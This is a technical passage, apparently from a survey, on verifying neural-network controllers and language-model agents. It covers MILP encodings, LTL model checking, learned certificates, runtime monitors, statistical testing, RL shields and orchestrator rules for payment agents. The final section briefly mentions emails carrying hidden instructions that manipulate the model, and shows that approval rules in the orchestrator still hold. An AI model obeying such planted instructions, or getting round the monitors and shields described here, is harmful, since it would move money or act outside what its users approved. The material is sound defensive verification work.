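The result for the third step is "unknown" because the true values may lie in a smaller range than the bounds. Here the bounds are wider than the true range because the method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, but y₁ can be 1 only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is also 1. In general, y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ ≥ x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. This difference is never positive, so z stays at 0 forever.

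**The exact encoding** keeps these connections. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, which looks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. To encode y = ReLU(v), where v lies between −M and M, we can add a variable δ that is 0 or 1 and require

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ v + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ.

If δ = 1, these constraints force y = v. If δ = 0, they force y = 0 and allow only v ≤ 0. For three steps of the example, the solver finds that the largest possible z is 0, which proves z ≤ 2.

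This precision takes a lot of computation. The example has three ReLUs per step, so three steps need nine variables δ, with 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Solvers can usually rule out many combinations together, but the worst-case solving time is exponential. Schilling and Zimmermann note that the problem is NP-complete even for a single pass through a ReLU network.

**Adaptive splitting** combines the two methods. The bounds show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is always x₁ + x₂ and needs no δ. This removes one variable per step and leaves 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The answer is still exact because the bounds exclude only cases that cannot occur.

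### From a few steps to for ever

For unbounded formulas, Hosseini and colleagues adapt three ideas from ordinary model checking: unrolling the system for a limited number of steps, searching for a lasso, and finding an inductive invariant. Since the problem is undecidable, each method may return "unknown".

Their table of what each method can do includes the operator R ("release"). The formula ψ R φ means that φ must be true up to and including the first moment when ψ is true, or forever if ψ is never true.

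| Method | □φ | ◇φ | ψ U φ | ψ R φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | can refute | can prove | can do both | can do both |
| Lasso search | neither | can refute | can refute | can refute |
| Invariant | can prove | can refute | can refute | can prove |

Unrolling can prove ◇φ if φ becomes true within the unrolling limit on every trace. An invariant can refute ◇φ if it implies that φ is never true.

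In the small network, z = 0 is an inductive invariant, which proves □(z ≤ 2). If the inputs stay the same, the system returns to the same state after one step, and this lasso refutes ◇(z ≥ 1). Real-valued systems often have no such loop. For example, the quantity y from the section on stability starts at 1 and halves at every step, so it never repeats a value. A lasso search therefore can't refute ◇(y ≤ 0), but the invariant y > 0 refutes it immediately.

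The lasso algorithm, as Hosseini and colleagues print it, contains a mistake. It computes the set of states the system can be in at each step, leaving out those where φ is true, and reports a loop if the sets for two different steps overlap. But the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose x starts at 0 or 1 and grows by 1 at each step. The first set is {0, 1} and the second is {1, 2}. Both contain 1, so the algorithm reports that ◇(x ≥ 5) is false, although it is true on every trace. A correct search must require that a single run returns to one of its own earlier states. The paper's definition of a lasso requires this, and its software may too.

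The framework finds invariants in two ways. It computes the minimal invariant, which is the set of reachable states, by building up from the initial states as in symbolic model checking. To find a maximal invariant, it starts with all conceivable states and repeatedly replaces the current set with the states reachable from it in one step, until φ is true in every remaining state. For the battery agent with θ = 1, this search needs only one step, because from any of the eight states, reachable or not, the next state has e ≥ 1.

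### What the experiments checked

Hosseini and colleagues tested the framework on small standard control tasks. Every agent was a network with one or two recurrent layers and a final linear layer. The tool ran bound propagation first, then the exact encoding with adaptive splitting, and stopped after 10,000 seconds.

In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The requirement was □(angle ≤ ε ∧ |position| ≤ 1) for four values of ε from 4.5 to 18 degrees. The search depth was at most nine steps, and the times are in seconds.

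| Recurrent layers | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 units | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| One of 32 units | 41.3 | timeout | 7,571.2 | timeout |
| Two of 16 units | 9.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

The tool refuted all four formulas for the smallest network and proved all four for the network with two layers. These proofs cover an unlimited future, which earlier tools for recurrent agents could rarely do. For the network with 32 units, the tool found a minimal invariant for 4.5 degrees. This already proves the three weaker requirements, because an angle that never exceeds 4.5 degrees never exceeds 18. The search for a minimal invariant also doesn't depend on ε, so it is odd that the weaker requirements took much longer.

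The formula also limits the angle on only one side, so as printed it would allow the pole to fall the other way as long as the cart stays near the centre. The missing absolute value may be a misprint, since the formula for the lander below uses |θ|.

In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The requirement was ◇(height ≥ 1 − ε), for four values of ε from 0.01 to 0.15, with a search depth of at most 20 steps. Checks of a network with 10 units took between 32 and 183 seconds, and checks of one with 20 units took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. For a network with two layers of 10 units, the tool finished the easiest of the four checks in 8,626 seconds and timed out on the others.

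The comparison with older tools used Lunar Lander. The network had two layers of 32 units. The formula ○ᵗ(|θ| < ε) required the lander's tilt θ to be less than ε in magnitude after exactly t steps, but didn't restrict it at earlier steps. The table gives the times in seconds for the smallest ε.

| Steps t | RNSVerify (2019) | Previous best (2023) | New method | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
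| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 | about 130 times |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 | 1.5 times |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 | 3.5 times |

In Hosseini and colleagues' results, the speedup over the previous best across the three values of ε is 1.3 to 1.7 times from four to eight steps and 3.5 to 4 times at ten. This is less than the speedup of around an order of magnitude that they claim for larger numbers of steps. Speedups of more than ten times occur only in the first three steps, where bound propagation alone was sometimes enough. The speedup over the 2019 tool is much larger, about 170 times at five steps.

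The last experiment had two or four agents that should spread out over the same number of landmarks. Each agent's network had two layers of 8 units, and each agent could start anywhere in a square. If *near* means that the first agent is close to some landmark, the two formulas were

- stability: ◇≤ᵗ□≤ᵗ *near*
- liveness: □≤ᵗ◇≤ᵗ *near*

for t up to 9. The time for a check grew almost exponentially with t.

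The deadlines change what these names mean. Both formulas constrain at most the next 2t steps, so both are safety properties in the sense used earlier. An agent that satisfies the "stability" formula may leave its landmark as soon as the time is up.

The reported results can't be right as printed either, probably because the labels were swapped. According to the paper, the ◇□ formulas hold and the □◇ formulas don't, but with equal deadlines the first implies the second. If *near* becomes true within t steps and stays true for another t, it is true at step t. Any stretch of t further steps that starts at or before step t includes step t, so the agent is near a landmark at some point in each stretch.

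### A proof about approximate physics

The real equations for these tasks contain sines and cosines, which are not piecewise linear. Hosseini and colleagues replace them with piecewise-linear approximations, so their proofs apply to the approximate environment. They note that these approximations can be arbitrarily precise, but small errors can add up. Suppose each step doubles any existing error and the approximation adds 0.001. After ten steps the error is 0.001 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 1.023. No fixed precision would be enough for an unbounded formula in this system.

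A proof carries over to the original system if the model includes the approximation error. For angles between −24 and 24 degrees, the range in Cart Pole, sin θ differs from θ (in radians) by less than 0.013. We can therefore replace sin θ by "any number within 0.013 of θ", rather than by θ itself, which would give a different system. The resulting model has all the original traces and some extra ones, so proofs carry over to the original, though counterexamples may not.

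*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) takes this second approach. Safety is undecidable when the environment has non-linear dynamics, regardless of the controller, so the method computes a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state and checks that it contains no unsafe states. The set should be as tight as possible, because a loose set can include unsafe states that the system never reaches, and the check then fails even though the system is safe.

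Counterexamples also need checking. The tool refuted the 18-degree limit for the smallest Cart Pole network at a search depth of one. If the pole starts upright, a single step would have to tip it by more than 18 degrees or move the cart a long way. An engineer should replay such a run in the original simulator before retraining the network.

### Learned certificates

The exact encoding needs a new copy of the network for every step, which makes even ten steps expensive. An inductive proof has to consider only one step. Control engineers often state such a proof as a certificate, a function of the state that meets certain conditions. A barrier certificate h proves safety if

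- h ≥ 0 in every initial state,
- h < 0 in every unsafe state, and
- no step leads from h ≥ 0 to h < 0.

The condition h ≥ 0 is then an inductive invariant. For the battery agent with θ = 1, we can use h = e − 1. To prove that a system reaches a target and stays there, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which plays the role of the rank.

Researchers may be unable to write down a suitable function for a complicated system, so they train a second neural network to represent it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure of training the network to meet the conditions on sampled states and then verifying that it meets them on the whole state space. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) extends the idea to general temporal specifications and uses a solver to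 check the trained certificate against the full model.

A learned certificate must be verified because it may meet the conditions on a million samples and still fail between them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that such a certificate carries no guarantee until it has been verified. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the training program adds that state and others near it to the data, then training and verification repeat. This process is not guaranteed to produce a valid certificate.

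*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) applies this method to several agents. Each agent must avoid its unsafe states (safety) and eventually reach its goal and stay there. The paper calls the second requirement liveness, but it has the form ◇□, which we call stability. Each agent i has its own barrier function and Lyapunov function Vᵢ, so the verifier can check many small problems instead of one large one.

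The agents still affect each other. Suppose that the rates of change of V₁ and V₂ satisfy

V₁′ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂

V₂′ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂

V₁ may rise for a while if V₂ is large, for instance when one robot makes way for another. But adding the two inequalities gives (V₁ + V₂)′ ≤ −(V₁ + V₂), so the total falls exponentially and both robots reach their targets. If the coefficient 1 were 3, the sum could grow and the proof would fail. Zhou and colleagues give a general condition on the matrix of coefficients that ensures convergence.

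The verifier of Zhou and colleagues uses discrete time steps and a neural network that has learned the dynamics instead of the real equations, so each condition has to hold with a margin large enough to cover the errors from both. This improves on a plain approximation but leaves two gaps. First, they measure the error of the learned dynamics only at grid points, and it may be larger between them. An engineer could close this gap with a limit on how fast the error changes, as in the earlier example of a voltage between readings. Second, every Vᵢ is 0 at the target and can't fall by any margin, so the check has to leave out a small region around the target. A separate proof then has to show that the system stays inside that region.

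Zhou and colleagues tested their controllers in simulations of four robots keeping formation among three obstacles, and of three vehicles following a leader. They also propose transferring certificates from small systems to large ones without a new check. But their theorem, as stated, matches each agent in the new system with a different agent in the verified one, so the new system can't have more agents. Transferring a certificate from four robots to forty would need a stronger theorem.

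Other certificates cover more of LTL. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) builds on closure certificates, functions T(x, y) of two states that are at least 0 whenever the system can get from x to y. For safety, the conditions are

- T(x, x′) ≥ 0 if x′ is the next state after x,
- T(x, y) ≥ λ·T(x′, y) for every state y, with λ > 0, and
- T is negative, by at least some fixed amount, from any initial state to any unsafe one.

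Applying the second condition backwards along a run extends the first, so T is at least 0 from an initial state to every state the system can reach from it, which means the system can't reach an unsafe state. For the battery agent with θ = 1, T(x, y) = (energy in y) − 1 meets all three conditions with λ = 1.

Such a certificate can also prove persistence. It uses a function that falls whenever the system visits certain states, which shows that the system visits them only finitely often. In principle, this method can prove any LTL formula, because we can apply it to the accepting states of the automaton for the negated formula.

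If the environment is random, a certificate may prove only that a property holds with some probability. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller for systems with continuous random disturbances, together with a certificate whose value is at least β in every unsafe state. The system then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 99% for β = 100. This bound doesn't prove the corresponding LTL formula, which has to be true of every trace.

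Fully verifying a neural certificate is often too slow for large networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking the certificate while the system runs, only over a finite lookahead from the current state. Each check is much smaller but covers only the states within that lookahead, so the system has to keep checking for as long as it runs.

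## What finite observation can establish

The methods described so far all need a model of the system, or at least its code or weights. A bank that buys a payment agent from another company may have none of these, in which case it can only watch the agent work. It then sees only the finite beginning of a trace, while our three requirements concern infinite traces.

### Three verdicts

A monitor is a program that reads the states of a run as they occur and reports on a formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give it three possible verdicts. If u is the sequence of states so far, the verdict on φ is

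- true if uβ satisfies φ for every infinite sequence β,
- false if uβ violates φ for every β, and
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

"False" therefore means that u is a bad prefix. The verdict "true" means that u is what Kupferman and Vardi call a good prefix.

Some formulas can get all three verdicts. For the payment formula ¬*transfer* U *approval*, the monitor outputs "?" until one of the two events happens. The verdict then becomes "true" if the approval comes first or in the same state as the transfer, and "false" otherwise. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of this form to detect a common error in C++ programs, where a program starts a thread before it has finished initialising.

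For the battery agent, the verdicts are less satisfying.

| States observed | □(e ≥ 1) | □(*req* → ◇*done*) | ◇□¬*req* → ◇□(e = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1: (3,1), (2,0), (3,0) | ? | ? | ? |
| θ = 0: (3,1), (2,1), (1,1), (0,0) | false | ? | ? |
| θ = 3: (3,1), (3,1), (3,1) | ? | ? | ? |

We proved that the θ = 1 agent never runs out of charge, but the monitor has no access to the agent's rule, so it must treat (0,0) as a possible next state. It can therefore report a violation of □(e ≥ 1) but can never confirm that the formula holds.

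The liveness and stability formulas get "?" however long the run is. The verdict can't be "false" because, as we saw earlier, neither formula has a bad prefix. It can't be "true" either, because the run might continue in a way that violates the formula. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later request might go unanswered, which would violate the liveness formula. The sequence might also continue with (2,0) forever, which would violate the stability formula.

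Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation of it will get a definite verdict. For these two formulas even the empty prefix is ugly, so there is no point in monitoring them.

### How the monitor works, and what a deadline changes

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor from two Büchi automata, one for φ and one for ¬φ. In each automaton they mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite sequence. If the automaton for φ can't be in a marked state after reading the prefix u, the verdict is "false". If the automaton for ¬φ can't be in one, the verdict is "true". The monitor therefore gives each verdict as early as possible. Its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though a program can avoid one of the exponentials by constructing the monitor's states only when the run reaches them.

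Another method, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each state to describe what the rest of the run must satisfy. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this method produces the same verdicts, provided that the program recognises when a rewritten formula is always true or always false.

We can follow the method by hand for the θ = 3 agent. Let φ be □(*req* → ◇*done*). In the state (3,1) a request is pending and *done* is false, so the rest of the run has to satisfy

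◇*done* ∧ φ

The next state is (3,1) again, and it leaves the same formula. If *done* became true with no new request waiting, the formula would return to φ. The monitor can only move between these two formulas, and neither is always true or always false.

Now let ψ be the version with a deadline, □(*req* → (*done* ∨ ○*done*)). After the first (3,1), the rest of the run has to satisfy

*done* ∧ ψ

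In the second state *done* is false, so the monitor reports a violation.

We can give stability a deadline too. The formula

□((¬*req* ∧ ○¬*req* ∧ ○○¬*req*) → ○○(e = 3))

requires a full battery by the third consecutive state without a request. The θ = 1 agent satisfies it. The θ = 0 agent may violate it after emptying its battery, by passing through (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), and a monitor can report this at (2,0). The new formula implies the old one but is stricter, since an agent that charged more slowly would still settle.

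Amara and colleagues give a general rule for formulas with time limits. A monitor can detect every violation if each "until" or "eventually" that has no time limit lies under an odd number of negations. To apply the rule to liveness, we write the formula without □ or →:

¬◇(*req* ∧ ¬◇*done*)

The outer ◇ lies under one negation and the inner ◇ under two, so the inner one needs a time limit.

Authors disagree about which formulas to call monitorable. Bauer and colleagues require only that there are no ugly prefixes. Amara and colleagues require a monitor that detects every violation, or one that detects every success. The formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □p meets the weaker requirement, because at any point before a verdict, a state where r holds would make it true and a state where none of p, q and r holds would make it false. But it fails the stronger requirement. If p holds for ever and q and r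 never do, the formula is true, and if q holds for ever and p and r never do, it is false. The monitor answers "?" for ever in both cases, so its user can't tell whether the formula is true or false.

A monitor can still be useful for a formula with ugly prefixes. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) observes that people usually discard such formulas, and studies how to check them partially. Suppose the payment agent has to satisfy (¬*transfer* U *approval*) ∧ □◇*report*. Until the approval comes, a monitor can catch an unapproved transfer. Once it comes, the monitor will never reach a verdict, so we can switch it off.

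### Counting runs

A monitor's "?" verdict does not indicate how likely a violation is. Statistical model checking estimates that likelihood by running the system many times and counting the violations.

Suppose a run violates □(e ≥ 1) with probability r. The probability that n independent runs contain no violation is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the probability r that a run violates the property were 0.1% or more, the probability of seeing 3,000 clean runs would be at most 5%. So 3,000 clean runs give 95% confidence that r is below about 0.1%. In general, n clean runs give a bound of about 3/n at this confidence level, so a bound of one in a million requires three million clean runs.

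The bound applies only to runs under the same conditions as the tests. If the tests always leave at least two steps between requests, the θ = 0 agent will pass any number of them, but its battery can go flat within three steps when requests come faster.

The length of the runs matters as much as their number. Take an agent that has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at every step, whatever happened before. In a run of 1,000 steps, its chance of a violation is about 0.1%, so it has about a 5% chance of passing the test with 3,000 runs. If we then leave it running:

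| Steps | Chance of no violation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |
| no limit | 0 |

An agent can therefore pass thousands of tests and still violate □(e ≥ 1) with probability 1. To extend the result to longer runs, we need to know more about the system, such as that it returns to its initial state after every 1,000 steps. Even then, the bound on violations grows with the number of repetitions.

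Liveness is even harder to establish, because if a test ends while a request is pending, we can't count it as a success or a failure. Katoen and colleagues note that statistical model checking is limited to safety properties for this kind of reason. If each request has a deadline, every sufficiently long test either passes or fails, and we can estimate how often the agent is late.

### When the probabilities are known

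A Markov chain is a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. If we know these probabilities, we can calculate the probability of a violation without running the system.

Take the θ = 0 agent and suppose that a request is pending at the start with probability ½ and that, whenever the agent has no unfinished request after a step, a new one arrives with probability ½. As long as the battery isn't empty, the agent is then equally likely to work, which lowers e by 1, or to charge, which raises it by 1 up to the limit of 3. Let Tₑ be the average number of steps until the battery is flat:

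T₁ = 1 + ½T₂

T₂ = 1 + ½T₁ + ½T₃

T₃ = 1 + ½T₂ + ½T₃

The solution is T₁ = 6, T₂ = 10 and T₃ = 12, so the battery goes flat with probability 1, after twelve steps on average. The system still doesn't satisfy ◇(e = 0) in LTL, because the energy never falls on the quiet trace, which is possible but has probability 0.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent chooses an action in each state, and the transition probabilities depend on that action. A rule for choosing actions, called a policy, turns the MDP into a Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker can find the highest or lowest probability of satisfying a formula across all policies.

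For this, the model checker combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula, as in ordinary model checking. The automaton has to be deterministic, because the right transition in a nondeterministic one might depend on random events that haven't happened yet. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for ◇□p, so one standard choice is a Rabin automaton. It has pairs of sets of states and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. The model checker finds the parts of the combined model where the agent can stay forever and meet this condition, then calculates the highest probability of reaching them.

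A small change to a probability requirement can determine whether finite evidence can refute it. Suppose that at each step a machine breaks with probability 0.4, finishes with probability 0.4, and otherwise tries again. It eventually breaks with probability exactly ½, but after any finite number of steps the probability that it has broken is less than ½. The requirement "it breaks with probability less than ½" is therefore false, but no finite part of the machine's behaviour refutes it. If a machine violated "at most ½" instead, the probability that it had broken would exceed ½ after finitely many steps, so finite evidence would refute the requirement. Katoen and colleagues classify the "at most" requirement as safety and the "less than" requirement as neither safety nor liveness.

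### Learning from an LTL objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't know the probabilities and has to learn a policy by trying actions. Usually a designer specifies a numerical reward for each step, and the agent learns to maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. Rewards that produce the intended behaviour are difficult to write, so researchers have also used LTL formulas as objectives. The agent then tries to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

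Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when an algorithm can guarantee success after a finite number of samples. For any ε and δ, the algorithm should find a policy whose probability of satisfying the objective is within ε of the best possible, with a chance of failure of at most δ. The number of samples it needs may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee has to hold in every environment.

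They proved that such an algorithm exists for a formula exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. This excludes almost all formulas that use □ or ◇, even simple safety formulas.

A two-state example, simplified from theirs, shows why. An agent in state g has two actions. The first keeps it in g, and the second moves it to state q with probability p > 0 and otherwise leaves it in g. The agent can leave q only if training is restarted. The objective is □¬q. An agent that always takes the first action succeeds with probability 1, while one that always takes the second succeeds with probability 0, because it eventually reaches q however small p is.

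The agent doesn't know which button is which, and until it has seen q, both look the same. The chance that it sees q within N presses is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a million presses and p equal to one in a billion, this is about 0.1%, and in all other cases the agent has to guess. More presses would help for this p, but for every N there is a p small enough to cause the same problem. In Yang and colleagues' version, the other button leads to a third state h with probability p, so the same argument also covers ◇h. They show that the algorithm needs at least

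N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5%, that is about 2,300 samples if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million.

The problem disappears if the objective is to avoid q for 100 steps. The wrong button then fails with probability at most 100p. If p is too small for the agent to notice, the choice of button hardly matters.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms on their own example, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. For each p, the algorithms almost always found a near-optimal policy once they had enough samples. The number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop sampling.

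Several replies to the theorem weaken one of its conditions. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues had already proposed an algorithm that requires the user to state the smallest transition probability in the environment. In the button example, suppose we know that p is at least 0.001. If the agent presses one button 3,000 times and never reaches q, it can conclude with 95% confidence that this button is harmless. The calculation is the same as for 3,000 clean test runs, but here the conclusion covers an unlimited future because we have ruled out smaller probabilities. That assumption is difficult to justify for a real environment.

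Another approach is to return a policy with whatever ε the data support. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) does this, but the ε it returns may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

Discounting instead changes the objective. In geometric LTL, proposed by Littman and colleagues in 2017, each temporal operator expires at a random time. If "always" has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, it lasts about 100 steps on average, and a button with p = 10⁻⁶ violates □¬q only about once in 10,000 runs. The agent can ignore a risk this small, but someone who wants the system to run for years needs a different objective.

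*Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) derives rewards and discounts from an LTL formula so that a policy with the highest expected discounted total also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. It extends the method to several objectives, giving safety the highest priority. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the number of samples needed to find a good policy. Yang and colleagues point out that in earlier such methods, including one by Bozkurt and others, the right discount depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. They conjecture, without proving it, that an objective with a fixed discount is learnable in their sense.

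### Shields

The agent in the button example learns which button is dangerous by reaching q. If q stands for a crash, we would rather prevent it. A monitor cannot do this because it reports a violation only once the violation is unavoidable. A shield acts earlier, by blocking or replacing actions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. The model must include everything the real environment might do in response to an action, but it can omit probabilities, rewards and any details that don't affect safety.

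A shield can be computed by solving a game between the agent and the environment. At each step, the environment chooses what the agent observes, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if it never violates the safety formula. To solve the game, we start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove every state where the agent has no action guaranteed to keep it within the remaining set. When no more states can be removed, those left form the winning region. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the agent in this region, whatever the environment does.

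Suppose the battery agent may choose between working and charging whenever a request is pending. For □(e ≥ 1), the safe states are those with energy 1 or more. Charging is possible in all of them and never lowers the energy, so the winning region contains them all. The shield blocks only working in (1,1). With the shield, even a learner that always tries to work will behave like the θ = 1 agent.

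In a modified version of the model, each request takes two steps, which the agent can't interrupt, and each step uses one unit of energy. If the agent is halfway through a request with energy 1, the state is safe, but the next step empties the battery, so the first round of the calculation removes this state. Starting a request with energy 2 leads to it, so the shield also blocks that and lets the agent start only with a full battery.

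Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, and up to 2 litres flow in per second while it is open. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres the tank could be full three seconds later. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

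A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. The second kind also works with a policy that has already been trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But this kind has to stay in place after training, because an agent whose unsafe choices were always replaced may never have learned to avoid them.

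Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation:

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a grid | violated the safety rules during learning | no violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | still crashed at the end of training | never crashed, and learned faster |
| Submarine video game | similar score | similar score, no violations of the two safety rules |
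| Water tank | reached an optimal policy | reached one sooner |

Shields didn't always lead to the best policy. In the larger grid, the agent found the shortest route only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and was not penalised for the unsafe ones. Conditions were also favourable because the grid models were exact and, in the video game, the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

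The guarantee depends on the model. If work sometimes uses two units of energy but in the model it always uses one, the shield will let the agent work in (2,1) and empty the battery. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that some approximate model is needed, since without one there is no way to know which actions are unsafe.

Shields of this kind enforce safety but not liveness. Charging in (3,1) never makes it impossible to finish the request later, so a shield that blocks only actions that make a violation unavoidable will let the agent charge forever. We can fix this with a deadline. If the agent may put off each request for at most one step, the shield allows only charging in (1,1), and in (2,1) and (3,1) it blocks charging once the request has waited a step. A request in (1,1) can't have waited already, because the agent would have spent that step charging and would now have at least 2 energy.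 The two rules therefore never conflict, and any learner behind this shield satisfies both safety and the deadline.

Later research addresses the need for an accurate model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) concerns environments whose inner workings are unknown, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) bases shields on proofs with parameters. Parameters are useful for the battery agent, for example. If a step of work uses at most c units, the agent can safely work whenever e ≥ c + 1, and this proof holds for every c. The shield can start with a cautious value such as c = 2 and switch to c = 1 if that turns out to be enough. But if the evidence for c = 1 is 3,000 consecutive steps that each used at most one unit, the safety guarantee is only as certain as that evidence.

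*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with environments where the requirement limits the probability of a violation. This limit must apply to the whole run. A shield that only limited the risk of each action to one in a million could still allow the agent from the section on counting runs, which has only a 37% chance of lasting a million steps without a violation.

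## Agents built on language models

A payment agent may be a language model that reads customers' emails and decides what to do next. A language model is also a neural network, but it can have billions of weights, far too many for the exact methods described earlier. Its input is text that grows at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

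Researchers therefore usually verify the ordinary program around the language model, which we will call the orchestrator. It sends text to the language model, reads the output and carries out tool calls, which are instructions such as "transfer 50 euros to this account". The orchestrator has fixed rules, so we can model it as a finite transition system and treat the language model as a component that may return any output at any step. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calls this component a nondeterministic oracle.

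### What the orchestrator can guarantee

Suppose the orchestrator handles one payment request at a time and follows these rules:

| Output of the language model | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|
| *ask* | asks the customer for approval, which the customer gives or refuses |
| *pay* | moves the money and closes the request if the customer has approved it, and otherwise returns an error message to the language model |
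| *give up* | reports failure and closes the request |
| anything else | returns an error message to the language model |

An approval expires when its request closes. The formula

□(*transfer* → *approved*)

is true whatever the language model returns, because only one rule moves money and that rule requires approval. The proof still holds if someone installs a newer language model, or if an email contains hidden instructions that manipulate the current one.

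However, the proof doesn't show that the payment is correct. If the language model supplies the account number, the number may be wrong. The orchestrator can compare the account and the amount with what the customer approved, and we can verify that rule too. But if the language model extracts the wrong amount from an invoice and the customer approves it, every formula about the order of events still holds.

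Liveness is harder because the formula □(*request* → ◇(*transfer* ∨ *failed*)) is false on a trace where the language model returns nonsense forever. We therefore have to assume that, while a request is open, the language model eventually returns a usable output, meaning either *give up*, or *pay* after an approval. A well-formed output is not enough, because a language model that asks for approval again after every refusal never closes the request.

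The orchestrator doesn't guarantee this assumption. A safer design reports failure after ten outputs that haven't closed the request. The number of outputs left is then a rank that falls with each output, so liveness requires only that every call to the language model and every question to the customer gets an answer or times out. Whether the payment succeeds still depends on the language model.

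### Thirty properties of a larger system

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a more elaborate system with two models. One of these, the host agent model, covers the part that deals with the user. A language model works out what the user wants and uses a registry of available agents and tools to divide the task into sub-tasks, some of which have to wait for others. The host agent then calls the agents and tools and combines their results. For example, a request to make a budget and invest $1,000 might involve one agent to gather market data, another to calculate the risk and a third to make the investment.

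The task lifecycle model follows a single sub-task through states such as *ready*, *dispatching*, *in progress*, *failed* and *completed*. There are 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the lifecycle. Here are six of them in the notation of this report:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every user request eventually gets a response | ∀□(*request* → ∀◇*response*) |
| The host agent calls only agents and tools that have passed validation | ∀□(*call*(x) → *validated*(x)) |
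| A sub-task enters *completed* only from *in progress* | ∀□(*completed* → *previous* = *in progress*) |
| A sub-task in *error* stays there | ∀□(*error* → ∀○*error*) |
| The host agent can reply to the user | ∃◇*response* |
| The language model can build a plan | ∃◇*plan* |

All 30 formulas use the path quantifiers of CTL. In 28 of them, every quantifier is ∀, and deleting the quantifiers gives an equivalent LTL formula. This doesn't work for every CTL formula, as the difference between ∀◇∀□s and ◇□s showed. The last two formulas in the table have no LTL equivalent, because removing traces from a system can make them false. A model checker for LTL can still test them indirectly. In a system with one initial state, ∃◇*response* is true exactly when □¬*response* is false.

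The paper describes ∃◇*response* as meaning that a reply is always reachable, but the formula for that is ∀□∃◇*response*. ∃◇*response* requires only that at least one possible run contain a reply, so a host agent that can answer once and then hang forever satisfies it.

The formula for *completed* has a different problem. If *previous* means the state one step earlier, a sub-task that finishes and stays in *completed* violates the formula at the next step. We can express the intended meaning as

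□((¬*completed* ∧ ○*completed*) → *in progress*)

Some of the requirements also conflict. A sub-task may start only when every sub-task it depends on is complete, and the host agent may reply only after it has started every sub-task. Suppose the risk calculation ends in *error* and the host agent doesn't replace the plan. The investment can then never start, so the host agent is never allowed to reply, even to report the failure, although the first formula in the table requires a response. The rule about replies is also too weak, because it allows a reply once every sub-task has started, even if none has finished.

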